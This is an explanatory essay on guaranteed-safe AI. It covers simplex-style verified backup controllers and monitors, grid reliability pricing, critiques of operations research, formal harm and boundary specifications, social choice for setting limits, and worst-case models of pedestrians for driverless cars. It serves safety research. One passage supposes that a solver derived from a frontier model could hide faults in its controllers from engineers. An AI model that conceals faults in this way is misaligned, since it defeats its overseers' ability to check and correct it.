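Engineers often want to use a controller that is too complicated to verify. The simplex architecture lets them do so by keeping a simpler, verified controller ready to take over. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi were working on such designs at Carnegie Mellon University by 1995, when they published *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. Crenshaw (2008) describes the version in Lui Sha's later paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

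Sorting a list is the clearest example. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a small checker tests the result. If the result is wrong, a slow but verified program sorts the list again. The output is then always right, whatever the fast program does, and the proof would still hold if a person sorting by hand replaced the fast program.

A controller has to act before anyone can inspect the final result, so the check must look ahead. In the original tank, which gains 10 units per step while its valve is shut, the verified rule "open above 80" prevents an overflow from any level up to 100. When a neural network controls the valve, a monitor calculates before each step the level that the network's choice would produce. If that level is 100 or less, the monitor allows the choice, because the verified rule could still prevent an overflow from there. Otherwise the verified rule takes over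 immediately. The network can therefore keep the valve shut at 90, where the verified rule would have opened it, but not at 95, because the level would reach 105.

Engineers need to verify only the backup, the monitor and the switch. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, describes the complex part as performing better but less reliably than the simple part. Safeguarded AI adopted the idea almost unchanged. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple asks for a backup policy that performs the task less well than the main policy but provably meets the specification in a wider variety of situations. The system would switch to the backup whenever verification of the main policy fails.

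The tank's monitor is weaker than the sorting checker because it depends on a level sensor and an assumption about the inflow, while the sorting checker only has to inspect the list. The monitor also checks only what its designers thought to measure, so it won't stop the network from ruining the valve by opening and shutting it at every step.

### Pricing a blackout

Operations researchers can put a preference into a model in several ways, and the choice of method can change the answer. Suppose a grid operator must decide whether to start a reserve plant for the evening. Starting it costs £60,000 and removes a 1% chance that 500 megawatt-hours (MWh) of demand will go unserved.

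One way is to attach a penalty to each MWh that people want and don't get, a price the industry calls the value of lost load. At £6,000 per MWh, the expected loss is 0.01 × 500 × £6,000 = £30,000, so the plant stays off. At £17,000, the expected loss is £85,000 and the plant runs. The decision changes at £12,000. The solver does the same arithmetic each time, so whoever supplied the price has in effect made the decision.

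Another way is to impose a constraint. If the operator requires the expected shortfall to be at most 1 MWh, the plant has to run, even if starting it costs £6 million, because the expected shortfall without it is 5 MWh.

Goal programming is a compromise between the two. People set targets, and the solver finds the option that misses them by the least. Suppose the targets are to spend no more than £40,000 and to keep the expected shortfall to 1 MWh. Running the plant would exceed the budget by £20,000, while leaving it off would exceed the shortfall target by 4 MWh. If the operator ranks reliability above the budget, the plant runs. If the operator weighs the misses against each other, the plant runs whenever avoiding a MWh of shortfall is worth more than £5,000. That is less than half the earlier threshold, although the costs and risks are the same, because goal programming doesn't count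 spending within the target.

Constraints and penalties can often be converted into each other. Britain's reliability standard is a constraint that limits expected supply shortages to 3 hours a year. Suppose an extra megawatt of capacity costs £51,000 a year and the penalty for unmet demand is £17,000 per MWh. The extra megawatt supplies one more MWh in each hour of shortage, so it breaks even at 3 hours of shortage a year. The 3-hour limit and the £17,000 penalty therefore lead to the same amount of capacity. If the penalty rises and the cost of capacity doesn't, the limit should fall. The government commissioned LCP Delta and Frontier Economics' *Exploring reliability standard metrics in net zero transition* to examine whether the standard still measures the right thing as the electricity system decarbonises.

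The official figures for the value of lost load come from asking people. The most widely used figure in Britain, from a 2011 study by the consultancy London Economics, is £23,575 per MWh in 2025 prices. *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, written by the consultancy NERA and published by the electricity networks' trade association, puts it at £23,271. NERA used a stated-preference survey, in which people typically choose between hypothetical options, such as a power cut with compensation or no power cut and no compensation. Analysts use the answers to estimate how much compensation people would accept for an interruption, then divide that by the electricity they would have used. If a household wants £10 for a one-hour power cut and would have used half a kilowatt-hour in that time, the value is £20,000 per MWh.

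The reserve plant runs at either official figure, with an expected loss of more than £116,000. The totals are nearly identical even though what people want has changed. NERA found that customers now ask for less compensation for a short interruption, perhaps because more of their devices have batteries, and that they also use less electricity. The two changes roughly cancel out in the value per MWh, which divides compensation by electricity use. People mind a winter power cut more than a summer one, but they use so much more electricity in winter that the winter figure per MWh is lower. NERA asks whether it is time to stop quoting the value per MWh at all.

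National Grid objects that a single value doesn't reflect how much customers' needs differ. If the customers who would lose the 500 MWh all put the value at £8,000, starting the plant wastes money. If some of them depend on medical equipment at home, even £23,271 may be far too low.

The 1% in the example also depends partly on people, since it comes from a forecast of how much electricity they will use. If a better forecast put the chance at 0.5%, the expected loss at £17,000 would be £42,500 and the plant would stay off. So the grid model does contain a model of human consumption, though not of human approval. People outside the model keep checking it. A Panel of Technical Experts (2025) reviews the yearly calculations of how much capacity Britain needs. Between 2014 and 2024 it made 93 recommendations for improving them, and the grid operator acted on most.

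### Ackoff's criticism

Russell Ackoff thought that operations researchers were solving the wrong problems. Ramage and Shipp (2020), in *Russell Ackoff*, write that he co-wrote the first textbook on operations research and presided over the field's American society in 1956. *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979) opens with the line "American Operations Research is dead even though it has yet to be buried", which INFORMS (2009) quoted in an obituary. In it, he attacked the field's idea of optimisation and its pursuit of objectivity.

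As Pidd explains the charge, practitioners had come to choose problems that suited their favourite techniques, or to distort problems until the techniques fitted. They also treated the future as something to predict and prepare for, when organisations can often change it. Ackoff called the situations managers face "messes", meaning sets of connected problems that get worse if someone optimises one in isolation.

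The reserve plant example illustrates his point. Suppose the operator could pay some factories £20,000 to stand ready to cut their consumption, which would lower the chance of a shortfall from 1% to 0.4%. At £17,000 per MWh, the remaining expected loss is £34,000, so this option costs £54,000 in total, compared with £60,000 for the plant. A solver given only "plant on" and "plant off" cannot select this option. It will choose the plant, which is provably the better of those two but costs £6,000 more than paying the factories. The modeller made the mistake before writing any equations, by taking demand as given.

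Ackoff's remedy was to plan with the people affected. They would start by designing the system they would choose today if they could replace the present one. He had worked this way since 1968 with residents of Mantua, a deprived neighbourhood of Philadelphia. The residents, whose slogan was "plan or be planned for", directed the university's researchers.

British researchers developed other methods for defining a problem before anyone tries to solve it, now called problem-structuring methods or soft operational research. The best known is Peter Checkland's soft systems methodology, in which participants write several short definitions of the same system from different points of view. Each definition must name who benefits or suffers, who does the work, what the system takes in and what it turns that into, who could shut it down, which outside limits apply and which outlook makes sense of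 it. An engineer might define the grid as a system that turns fuel into uninterrupted supply, while a factory owner might define it as one that matches supply and use at an acceptable price. The factory owner's definition makes the missing option easy to see.

Tomlinson (1980), in *Doing Something About the Future*, disputed Ackoff's diagnosis. Drawing on experience at Britain's National Coal Board, he argued that critics had judged the field by its publications. Textbooks described a manager who hands over a problem and an analyst who takes it away, solves it and brings back the answer. Tomlinson said this bore little relation to reality, because both people's understanding of the problem changes in the meantime and the answer no longer fits. In successful teams the analysts worked alongside management and redefined the problem as they went. Pidd describes a survey that gives this some support,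 in which British practitioners in the mid-1980s reported little explicit use of the traditional mathematical techniques and said they needed political skill to get anything done.

This defence concedes a good deal to Ackoff. If the work went well because managers and analysts kept talking, then setting the objective first and finding the solution afterwards was not what made it succeed. A practitioner made a similar admission in *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems*, published in 1980, writing that operations researchers knew about messes but kept putting optimising models into them. But Ackoff was too pessimistic about the mathematics. Pidd points to the large optimisation models that companies use to set prices from day to day, which matter to strategy.

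Pidd also warns that analysts can use rationality as a weapon. If they believe their analysis is complete and correct, they can conclude that anyone who disagrees is irrational and that the only remaining task is to persuade them. A proof certificate could make this worse. A resident who objects to a certified transit network may have found a gap in the specification, but an analyst with a valid proof can easily take the objection as a failure to understand the proof.

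### What changes with a stronger solver

Much of the practice in control engineering and operations research carries over to guaranteed-safe AI. People's preferences are given to the machine as numbers and formulas that outsiders can read and dispute, such as the value of lost load that National Grid uses, and the machine needs no other input from people. A small verified component can also limit what a large unverified one does, regardless of how the large one works internally.

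But this division of labour had little to do with why the old solvers were harmless. The program that computed a regulator had no information beyond its equations, so it could not have made a bad controller look good. If the weights were wrong, the pump slammed or the level drifted, and the engineer noticed. A solver that starts as a copy of a frontier model may have information it could use to hide such faults.

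Their users could also change their minds easily. An engineer who disliked a controller could alter a weight and run the program again, and a grid operator who misjudged one evening could try again the next day. Some decisions were harder to revise, since a power station takes years to build and the value of lost load from 2011 stayed in use for more than a decade. But most mistakes in an objective showed up while people could still correct them. If a powerful AI system carries out a plan that nobody can undo, engineers can no longer work by trial and error, and the specification has to contain much of what they used to supply by watching and objecting.

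Finally, the old solvers usually chose among options that people had thought of, which hid many faults in their objectives. One example is the value of lost load, a flat price for each MWh not supplied. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long-duration supply interruptions* (2025) starts from this value but adds other costs, because the value omits some harms that only long power cuts cause. At a flat price, a hundred similar homes without power for an hour cost the same as one home without power for a hundred hours. That did little damage while engineers decided who would lose power and for how long. If a solver decides, and switching between homes costs even a pound, the cheapest plan is to cut off one home for the full hundred hours.

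## How do human preferences become a formal specification?

Suppose a resident beside the transit line tells the planners, "I don't want the night trains to wake me up." No verifier can check that sentence, because the world model has variables for trains, tracks and sound levels but not for whether the resident wakes up. Somebody has to restate the wish using the model's variables. In the Safeguarded AI design, people do this with the help of elicitors.

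The elicitor might start by proposing the sound level at the bedroom window, which the world model can calculate from a train's speed and distance. The resident agrees to a limit of 50 decibels. "Night" becomes 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. Nobody can promise that no train will ever brake hard, so the limit also needs a probability, and they settle on 1% per night. The result is:

P(loudest moment at the window between 23:00 and 06:00 > 50 dB) ≤ 0.01

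The inequality has to hold in every kind of weather and for every state of the track that the model allows.

Each step settled something the resident had left open. A limit on average noise, for example, would have allowed one very loud train a night. Even a 1% chance of a bad night comes to three or four bad nights a year.

The next step is the fault-finding that davidad wanted from some elicitors, which is a search for events that satisfy the formula but that the resident would hate. One example is a train at 49 decibels every two minutes until dawn. When the resident sees this, they add a limit on the number of trains. The process has no natural end, so it stops when nobody can think of another such case or when everyone loses patience.

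### When does a controller harm someone?

Nearly everyone shares the wish that an AI controller should not hurt people. The formula that Dalrymple gave for it in the 2024 thesis reads in full:

E_ω∼Ω ( ∃v:V  Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

The symbols mean the following:

- ω is one complete scenario, in which everything the model leaves uncertain, such as the weather or a breakdown, has a definite value. Ω is the probability distribution that scenarios come from.
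- WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω) is what happens in scenario ω when the AI controller fills the slot S in the world model. With DoNothing in the slot, it is what happens in the same scenario if the controller never acts.
- Harmed(v) is true if person v comes to harm in that course of events.
- ∃v:V means "there is at least one person v", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".
- E is the average over all scenarios. The statement in brackets counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, so its average is a probability.

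In words, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody comes to harm who would have been fine if the controller had done nothing.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely scenarios, each with at most one person at risk. If the controller does nothing, someone is harmed in 50 of them. Controller A prevents none of these harms and causes no new ones, so the probability in the formula is 0 and A passes.

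Controller B prevents 49 of the 50 injuries but causes 2 in scenarios where nobody would otherwise have come to harm. The number of scenarios in which someone is harmed falls from 50 to 3, or by 94%. B still fails, because its probability of causing a new injury is 2 in 10,000. That probability has to be *below* 1 in 10,000, so even one new injury would have been too many.

Anyone who wanted as few injuries as possible would choose B. The formula reflects a different moral view, that injuring someone is worse than failing to save someone. Many people hold that view, and it has the practical advantage of stopping a controller from sacrificing one person to save several others. But no measurement of a railway or a power grid could show that the view is right, so someone had to choose to put it in the formula.

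Using the symbol ∃ is another moral choice. It means the specification limits the probability that anyone comes to new harm, regardless of how many people are harmed or how badly. A controller with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing a thousand people passes, while one with a 1 in 5,000 chance of breaking somebody's wrist fails.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. If a hospital ventilator does nothing, its patient dies. Because the patient is already harmed in the baseline, the formula never counts an injury to that patient, so a controller that carelessly causes brain damage would pass.

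In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that handles this case better. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the situation has a default utility. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some other action would have led to a better one. Suppose death has utility 0, brain damage 0.3 and recovery 0.9, and the default is 0.8 because patients can expect competent care. Brain damage is below 0.8 and proper ventilation would have avoided it, so the controller has caused harm.

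This definition also changes the result for the two earlier controllers. If the default is that people stay unhurt, A causes harm in at least 49 scenarios, because acting as B does would have prevented those injuries. B causes harm in 2, or 3 if its remaining injury was preventable. With a limit of 5 in 10,000, B passes and A fails. However, people now have to agree on a default for every situation, and Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition just a starting point. Ammann's 2026 thesis kept the comparison with doing nothing as its example.

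### How little would be enough?

davidad's plan doesn't require a formula for everything people value, which seems hopeless to write if one wish about injuries needs this much care. The plan rests on what he called the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means to do with duties and permissions). He proposed that there is a set of features of the world's future, all understandable to people, that technology within the reach of science can keep at zero. He also proposed that if every feature stays near zero, humanity very probably survives. During an early period, while the system was still building what it needed, he would have scored only the changes its own actions made to these features.

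Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, explain the idea with an analogy from Davidad. Someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that a concert won't damage their hearing if the sound stays below 80 decibels. The feature here would be the number of decibels above 80. If it stays at zero, the audience's hearing is safe whatever the band plays, so the specification can leave out whether the concert is any good.

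The analogy works because people already understand much about ears, and a cheap meter can measure loudness. But a sound limit doesn't protect anyone from a collapsing roof. A specification for a very powerful AI system would need a feature for every serious way things could go wrong, and the hypothesis is that a list of such features exists and that people could understand it.

How long the list has to work also matters. According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad was optimistic about finding conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. They thought relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. In his 2022 post, davidad suggested that the top-level policy might run for "some number of decades", so their worry applies to his plan as he first wrote it.

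### Boundaries

davidad hoped to write many of these features in terms of boundaries. The intuition is that people can be fairly safe from an AI system that never intrudes on them, even if it has no idea what makes their lives go well.

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* formalizes this by dividing the state of the world into four parts. For a person, the viscera (V) are everything inside. The passive boundary (P) is where the world acts on the person, such as the eyes and ears. The active boundary (A) is where the person acts on the world, such as the hands and voice. The environment (E) is everything else.

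P and A together form an approximate Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. If the separation is perfect, someone who knows the person's present state, including what their senses are registering, can't predict their next state any better by also looking at the environment. Critch measures departures from this with mutual information, the quantity Kumar and Garrabrant used for their worry about audits. Writing V′ and A′ for the values one step later, the infiltration in that step is

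I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Infiltration is how much the environment reveals about the person's next state beyond what V, A and P already do. In an ordinary conversation it is about zero, because the words reach the ears before they affect anything further in. But suppose a coin toss decides whether a hidden gunman fires, and nothing in the victim's body or senses yet reflects the result. Someone who knows the toss knows whether the victim's organs will be intact a moment later, so the infiltration is one bit. Critch also defines exfiltration, in which information leaves a person without passing through their actions, as it might in a secret brain scan.

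A specification that protects people's boundaries can rule out violence and pandemics, because both involve something that enters from outside, but cancer starts and grows inside. As davidad told Kolly and Segerie, his system would probably not be able to stop people dying of cancer, because treating them would conflict with preserving their boundaries. The harm formula has the same gap, because a patient's death from cancer is not a new harm if it would have happened anyway. He accepted this gap because he wanted the specification to prevent catastrophes, and he thought it could do that without much ethics.

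This also means that a lie doesn't count as an intrusion, since it arrives through the ears like any other sentence. Low infiltration therefore doesn't protect against the manipulation that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written exchange, davidad raises the opposite problem, that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour even if the patient had consented. Critch answers by distinguishing crossing a boundary from violating it. His example is two single-celled organisms that open up to exchange DNA. If each opens by following its own decision rule, nothing has violated either boundary. davidad thought a full theory of this kind would be better than his own version, but he could not see how to fill in the mathematics.

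A specification that depends on consent still needs a human model in the broad sense, because a verifier can distinguish a surgeon from an attacker with a knife only if the formal problem contains some description of how the patient decides. That description might be as simple as a signed form that the world model treats as consent. But a signed form doesn't show whether the patient understood it, and a specification that required understanding would need a much richer model of the patient.

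davidad also agreed that boundaries could not cover everything, and that clean air and clean water would probably need conditions of their own. Someone commenting on the exchange raised harder cases, such as whether euthanasia is always a violation and how much alcohol one person may serve another. The same commenter noted that the boundaries of property and towns depend on local law and custom, so mathematics alone could not locate them.

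Others have questioned whether a Markov blanket can pick out a living thing. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reports an objection that uses the example of a grasshopper that might jump either way. If the model's variables describe small regions of space and time, any fixed set of them will either include some empty air or miss some of the grasshopper. Demski, an AI safety researcher, no longer endorses the objection. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that living systems continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so stable Markov blankets are not a feature of organisms. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define life by Markov blankets. But an engineer needs only variables that stand for a particular person for as long as the guarantee lasts, which seems manageable for an afternoon but much harder for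 decades.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety on a scale from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Level | Kind of specification | Night trains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Engineers run the trains and hope |
| 1 | Human judges rely on intuition and preference | A panel of residents says whether a timetable seems acceptable |
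| 2 | Ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets | "Don't disturb people's sleep" |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | At most 50 dB at any bedroom window |
| 4 | Logical formulas in which neural networks recognise some human concepts | P(Disturbed) ≤ 0.01, where a network decides what counts as "Disturbed" |
| 5 | Formulas that AI assembles from parts, all of which people audit | Separate definitions of noise, vibration and waking, each reviewed |
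| 6 | Hand-written formulas for broad properties that take great effort to formalise | A full formal account of harm to health |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in any context | Everything anyone could want from a railway, or from anything else |

Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications, for example to keep robots from colliding. The level of Dalrymple's harm formula depends on how "Harmed" is defined. If a neural network recognises harm, the formula is at level 4, and the network's learned model of what people object to becomes part of the specification. If AI drafts the definition and people audit every part, as planned in Safeguarded AI, the formula is at level 5. The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is in effect a conjecture that nobody will need level 7.

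A specification is sometimes easier to write when it covers more of the system. Nobody can write a formula for when a car's camera software has correctly recognised a pedestrian, because that would mean defining a pedestrian in pixels. But a formula for the whole car only has to require that the car doesn't hit anyone.

It is harder to formalise the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because this needs a world model detailed enough to predict what will happen to people who follow the advice. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

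Dalrymple and colleagues exclude specifications that can never be fully satisfied, because a system would never stop exploiting their flaws. Once every window is at or below 50 decibels, the noise limit gives the solver no reason to make the trains quieter. If the instruction were "as quiet as possible", the solver could always slow the trains further or wall off another street, and the quietest option would be to run no trains at all.

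For this reason they require the level of satisfaction to have an upper bound. The solver also needs a threshold that it can actually reach, which is why davidad's hypothesis requires that the features can be brought to zero in practice. Suppose a design scores 1 − 1/(1 + m), where m is the number of metres of noise barrier. The score never exceeds 1, but every extra metre raises it, so the solver could keep adding barrier indefinitely.

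Even a reachable threshold removes only some of the optimisation pressure if the system also has another objective. If faster trains are louder and the solver minimises journey times, it will tend to run trains right at the 50-decibel limit. People who set a limit should therefore choose a level they would accept every night.

### Whose preferences count?

The resident wants quiet, but the commuters want late trains. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such disagreement about how AI systems should behave as fundamentally unsolvable, but adds that people have accepted ways of managing it, such as voting. davidad proposed managing it with the bargaining solver.

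Kolly and Segerie object that this substitutes a political bargain for an answer to what the AI should aim for. Someone has to decide who the stakeholders are, whether they include religions, companies or future generations, and how much weight each one gets. The weights can change the result. In the earlier transit example, the bargaining rule with equal weights selected network B, worth 5 to commuters and 5 to residents, over network A, worth 8 and 2. If commuters count twice, their gain enters the product twice. A then scores 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 and B scores 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, so A wins.

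davidad accepted that his approach depends on saying something substantive about who gets bargaining power, and he mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. He also thought the bargain had a political advantage, because governments and companies would be more willing to develop AI together if they could see how they would share control of it. That may be true, but they would have to agree on the weights before a solver could help them agree on anything else.

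ARIA set aside £3.4 million for research on such questions in October 2024. It invited proposals on topics including better ways for groups to deliberate about specifications, bargaining methods, and ways to draw up societal risk curves. A risk curve, which nuclear regulators and others use, limits how often accidents that kill at least N people may happen. It might allow one fatal accident a century, but only one in 100,000 years that kills a hundred people or more. This would fix one defect of the harm formula, which treats harm to one person the same as harm to a thousand.

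ARIA chose six teams. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads work on deliberative AI specifications. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute work on better formal models of society. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI leads a project on law-following AI. Law is an attractive source of specifications because legislatures and courts have already done much of the bargaining, but they wrote the results for human judges to interpret. Two other teams work on how AI research organisations should govern themselves and on verifying safety without revealing private information.

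The sixth project, led by Markus Brill, applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), including Brill, ask which options a society should consent to and leave the choice among those options for later. Similarly, in guaranteed-safe AI, the specification defines which options are acceptable and the solver chooses among them.

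In this model, each voter scores every option and says which ones they find acceptable. The group can reject an option if too few people accept it, if it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or if a clearly better option is available.

The railway example shows how these reasons work together. Suppose 100 people consider ten timetables, ranging from one to ten trains a night. The 35 who live beside the track prefer fewer trains and accept at most four. The other 65 prefer more trains but would accept any of the ten timetables. If an option needs the support of half the voters, all ten pass, including ten trains a night, which is the worst option for the neighbours.

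To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, which lets any group of voters block a share of the options proportional to its size. A group S out of n voters can block an option if none of its members accepts it and all of them prefer more than a fraction 1 − |S|/n of the options to it. For the 35 neighbours, that fraction is 0.65. All of them prefer seven of the ten timetables to the one with eight trains, and 0.7 is more than 0.65, so they can block it. They can also block the timetables with nine and ten trains. They prefer only six timetables to the one with seven trains, so they cannot block that one.

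If people could block options they accept, the 65 could block every timetable with six trains or fewer. That would leave only the timetable with seven trains, which the neighbours reject, even though all 100 people accept any timetable with up to four. Because nobody may block an option they accept, the timetables with one to seven trains survive. The third reason then removes those with five, six and seven, because some people reject them while everyone accepts the others. The specification becomes "at most four trains a night", and the solver can look for the best service within it.

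Dong and colleagues recommend a variant in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people accept that option. They also tested various rules on five datasets from elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral dilemmas. Rules that could break one of the principles in theory did break it on the real data. This is good evidence that the principles matter, but it doesn't show how people would vote on formulas. Somebody also has to draw up the ten timetables first, and Ackoff's complaint about missing options applies to that step, since nobody proposed quieter trains.

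The model also requires voters to score every possible timetable, which few residents could do. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), which ARIA also supported, studies how to use questions to find a lottery over options that everybody accepts. Most current AI systems give the public very little say. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a voting rule that selects an output based on stakeholders' stated preferences. Many existing systems ignore those preferences, which makes them worse in one respect than a dictatorship, where at least one person's preferences count.

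### Do people have preferences to write down?

This all assumes people have preferences that a good enough process could record. One objection in the discussion under davidad's 2022 post is that humans don't carry a formal specification "printed on the inside of our skulls". People are also bad at judging formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long.

davidad was hopeful about the second problem. He thought the best formal descriptions might turn out to be surprisingly short, and he pointed to Google, where at least three people had reviewed each of several billion lines of code. Programmers can run code and see what it does, however, while a resident would have to live with a specification for months to find out what it allows.

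Code review does not help with the first problem either. The resident may have had no opinion about decibels until the elicitor mentioned them. They might have said 45 after a bad night, or 60 after visiting a friend who lives under a flight path. If so, the limit of 50 is partly a product of the conversation. Preferences also change over longer periods, as British electricity customers' preferences about power cuts did.

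Ammann seems to accept much of this. In her thesis, elicitation means helping people to reflect on their goals as well as to express them, and she wants specifications to come close to "what affected publics would endorse on reflection". By this standard, a specification no longer has to match a preference people already had, but they should still stand by it once they have thought it over. This is more realistic but harder to check, because what people conclude may depend on who helps them to think.

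Another reply is that people can revise a specification. If operators deploy a system for a limited period and verify it again before renewing, the resident can ask for 45 decibels next year. This works well for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as a timetable, but badly for a tunnel that has already been built.

Davidad's modest aims probably do most to weaken the objection. Someone who can't decide between 45 and 50 decibels is still likely to be sure that a machine must not kill them. The objection therefore has much more force against specifications that balance noise against late trains than against those that forbid catastrophes. But even a ban on injuries needs a maximum acceptable probability, and a stricter limit may rule out a controller that would have prevented many injuries. Few people have a settled view on whether the limit should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, so they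 will have to form one while a person or machine is asking them.

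## How are people represented inside the world model?

A verifier can check a limit on injuries only if the world model describes what the people near a machine might do, even when those people's preferences stay in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to include human behaviour in many cases. They give the example of a self-driving car whose world model includes "models of humans and their preferences and objectives". This is a human model by Kumar and Garrabrant's definition, and the solver works with it directly.

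They also doubt that anyone can build a good model of human behaviour. It would have to be accurate enough to predict people and readable enough for experts to audit, and people are probably too complicated for a model to be both. They add that a highly accurate model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Engineers who relied on it would be trusting one powerful AI system to check another.

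They avoid this problem by using nondeterminism, which let the tank's inflow take any value from 0 to 20 in the earlier example. The world model lists what a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The list can be short and readable no matter how complicated the person is.

### Six levels of world model

The table below gives Dalrymple and colleagues' full ranking of world models. The right-hand column applies it to an invented case in which a driverless car approaches a pedestrian.

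| Level | Kind of world model | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Engineers train the car on recorded traffic and hope that new traffic is similar |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network generates video of what the pedestrian might do next |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature | The generator proposes many theories of how people cross roads, and the published ones rank high |
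| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts | Traffic researchers have checked everything that affects the chance of someone stepping out |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | A top speed for pedestrians, derived from the mechanics of the body |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The car is safe whatever pedestrians do, and whatever the laws of physics are |

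The top of the scale is hard to reach for anything that involves people. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect knowledge of physics isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe. Whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb is at least as hard to determine from physics alone.

They therefore allow a system to mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker models of its interactions with society. That is sensible, but a proof is only as reliable as the weakest model it uses. If a car's brakes are modelled at level 4 and pedestrians at level 1, the claim that the car won't hit anyone is only at level 1.

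### Three ways to describe a pedestrian

Engineers can describe the pedestrian with a set of allowed behaviours, a probability model or a learned predictor.

| Representation | What the solver gets | Guarantee | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of allowed behaviours | "Moves at up to 2 m/s, in any direction, at any time" | No collision, whatever the pedestrian does within the set | Someone does something outside the set, or the set is so wide that no useful plan passes |
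| Probability model | "Steps out once in 50,000 times" | An upper limit on the probability of a collision | The real frequency is higher, or it changes |
| Learned predictor | A forecast of this pedestrian's path | None by itself, though engineers can add a statistical safety margin | The situation differs from the training data, or the solver finds plans for which the forecast is too hopeful |

The set contains the least information about people. A solver given only pedestrians' top speed cannot work out what they notice, want or would approve of, so this representation comes closest to avoiding human models. But its numbers matter a great deal, as a small calculation shows.

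### When can a car pass someone?

The pedestrian stands 3 metres from the car's path. The car is 4.5 metres long, takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². If it passes the pedestrian, it does so at a constant speed v. The pedestrian may set off towards the path at any moment, at any speed up to w, and the specification is that the two never collide.

The car can stay safe by stopping short of the place where the pedestrian would cross, covering 0.5v metres while reacting and v²/12 metres while braking. Once it is too close to stop, its whole length must pass that place before the pedestrian can get there, which takes the pedestrian at least 3/w seconds.

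A proof has to cover the changeover. At the last point where the car can still stop, its front is 0.5v + v²/12 metres from the crossing place, and its back is 4.5 metres further away. The time it needs to clear is therefore

T = (0.5v + v²/12 + 4.5) / v = 0.5 + v/12 + 4.5/v

and the verifier can certify passing only if T ≤ 3/w.

Suppose the pedestrian may move at 2 m/s, a very brisk walk. Then 3/w is 1.5 seconds, and the condition becomes v/12 + 4.5/v ≤ 1. Multiplying by 12v and rearranging gives

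v² − 12v + 54 ≤ 0, or (v − 6)² + 18 ≤ 0.

A square is never negative, so no speed satisfies this. At any speed, there is a stretch of road where the car can neither stop nor be guaranteed to clear in time, so the verifier can never certify it to pass.

If the limit is 1.5 m/s instead, the pedestrian needs 2 seconds, and the condition becomes

v² − 18v + 54 ≤ 0, or (v − 9)² ≤ 27.

This holds for speeds between about 3.8 and 14.2 m/s (14 and 51 km/h). A slower car takes too long to move its full length out of the way, and a faster one needs so much road to stop that its last chance to brake comes too early.

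Changing the assumed walking speed by half a metre per second changes the answer from "never" to "at most ordinary town speeds". The answer changes at about 1.74 m/s, because T cannot fall below 1.72 seconds at any speed. To cover sprinters at 10 m/s, an engineer would have to keep the car from passing anyone within 17 metres of its path, which rules out most streets with a pavement.

### Reasonable worst cases

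The best-known attempt to choose such limits for real traffic is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS aims to prove that a car will never cause an accident. It does not try to prove that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot avoid a neighbour who swerves into it. RSS borrows from the legal duty of care, under which drivers must allow for other people's reasonable mistakes but not for everything they could conceivably do.

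Its rule for following another car on a straight road sets a minimum distance:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, might accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at B or less. If d is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

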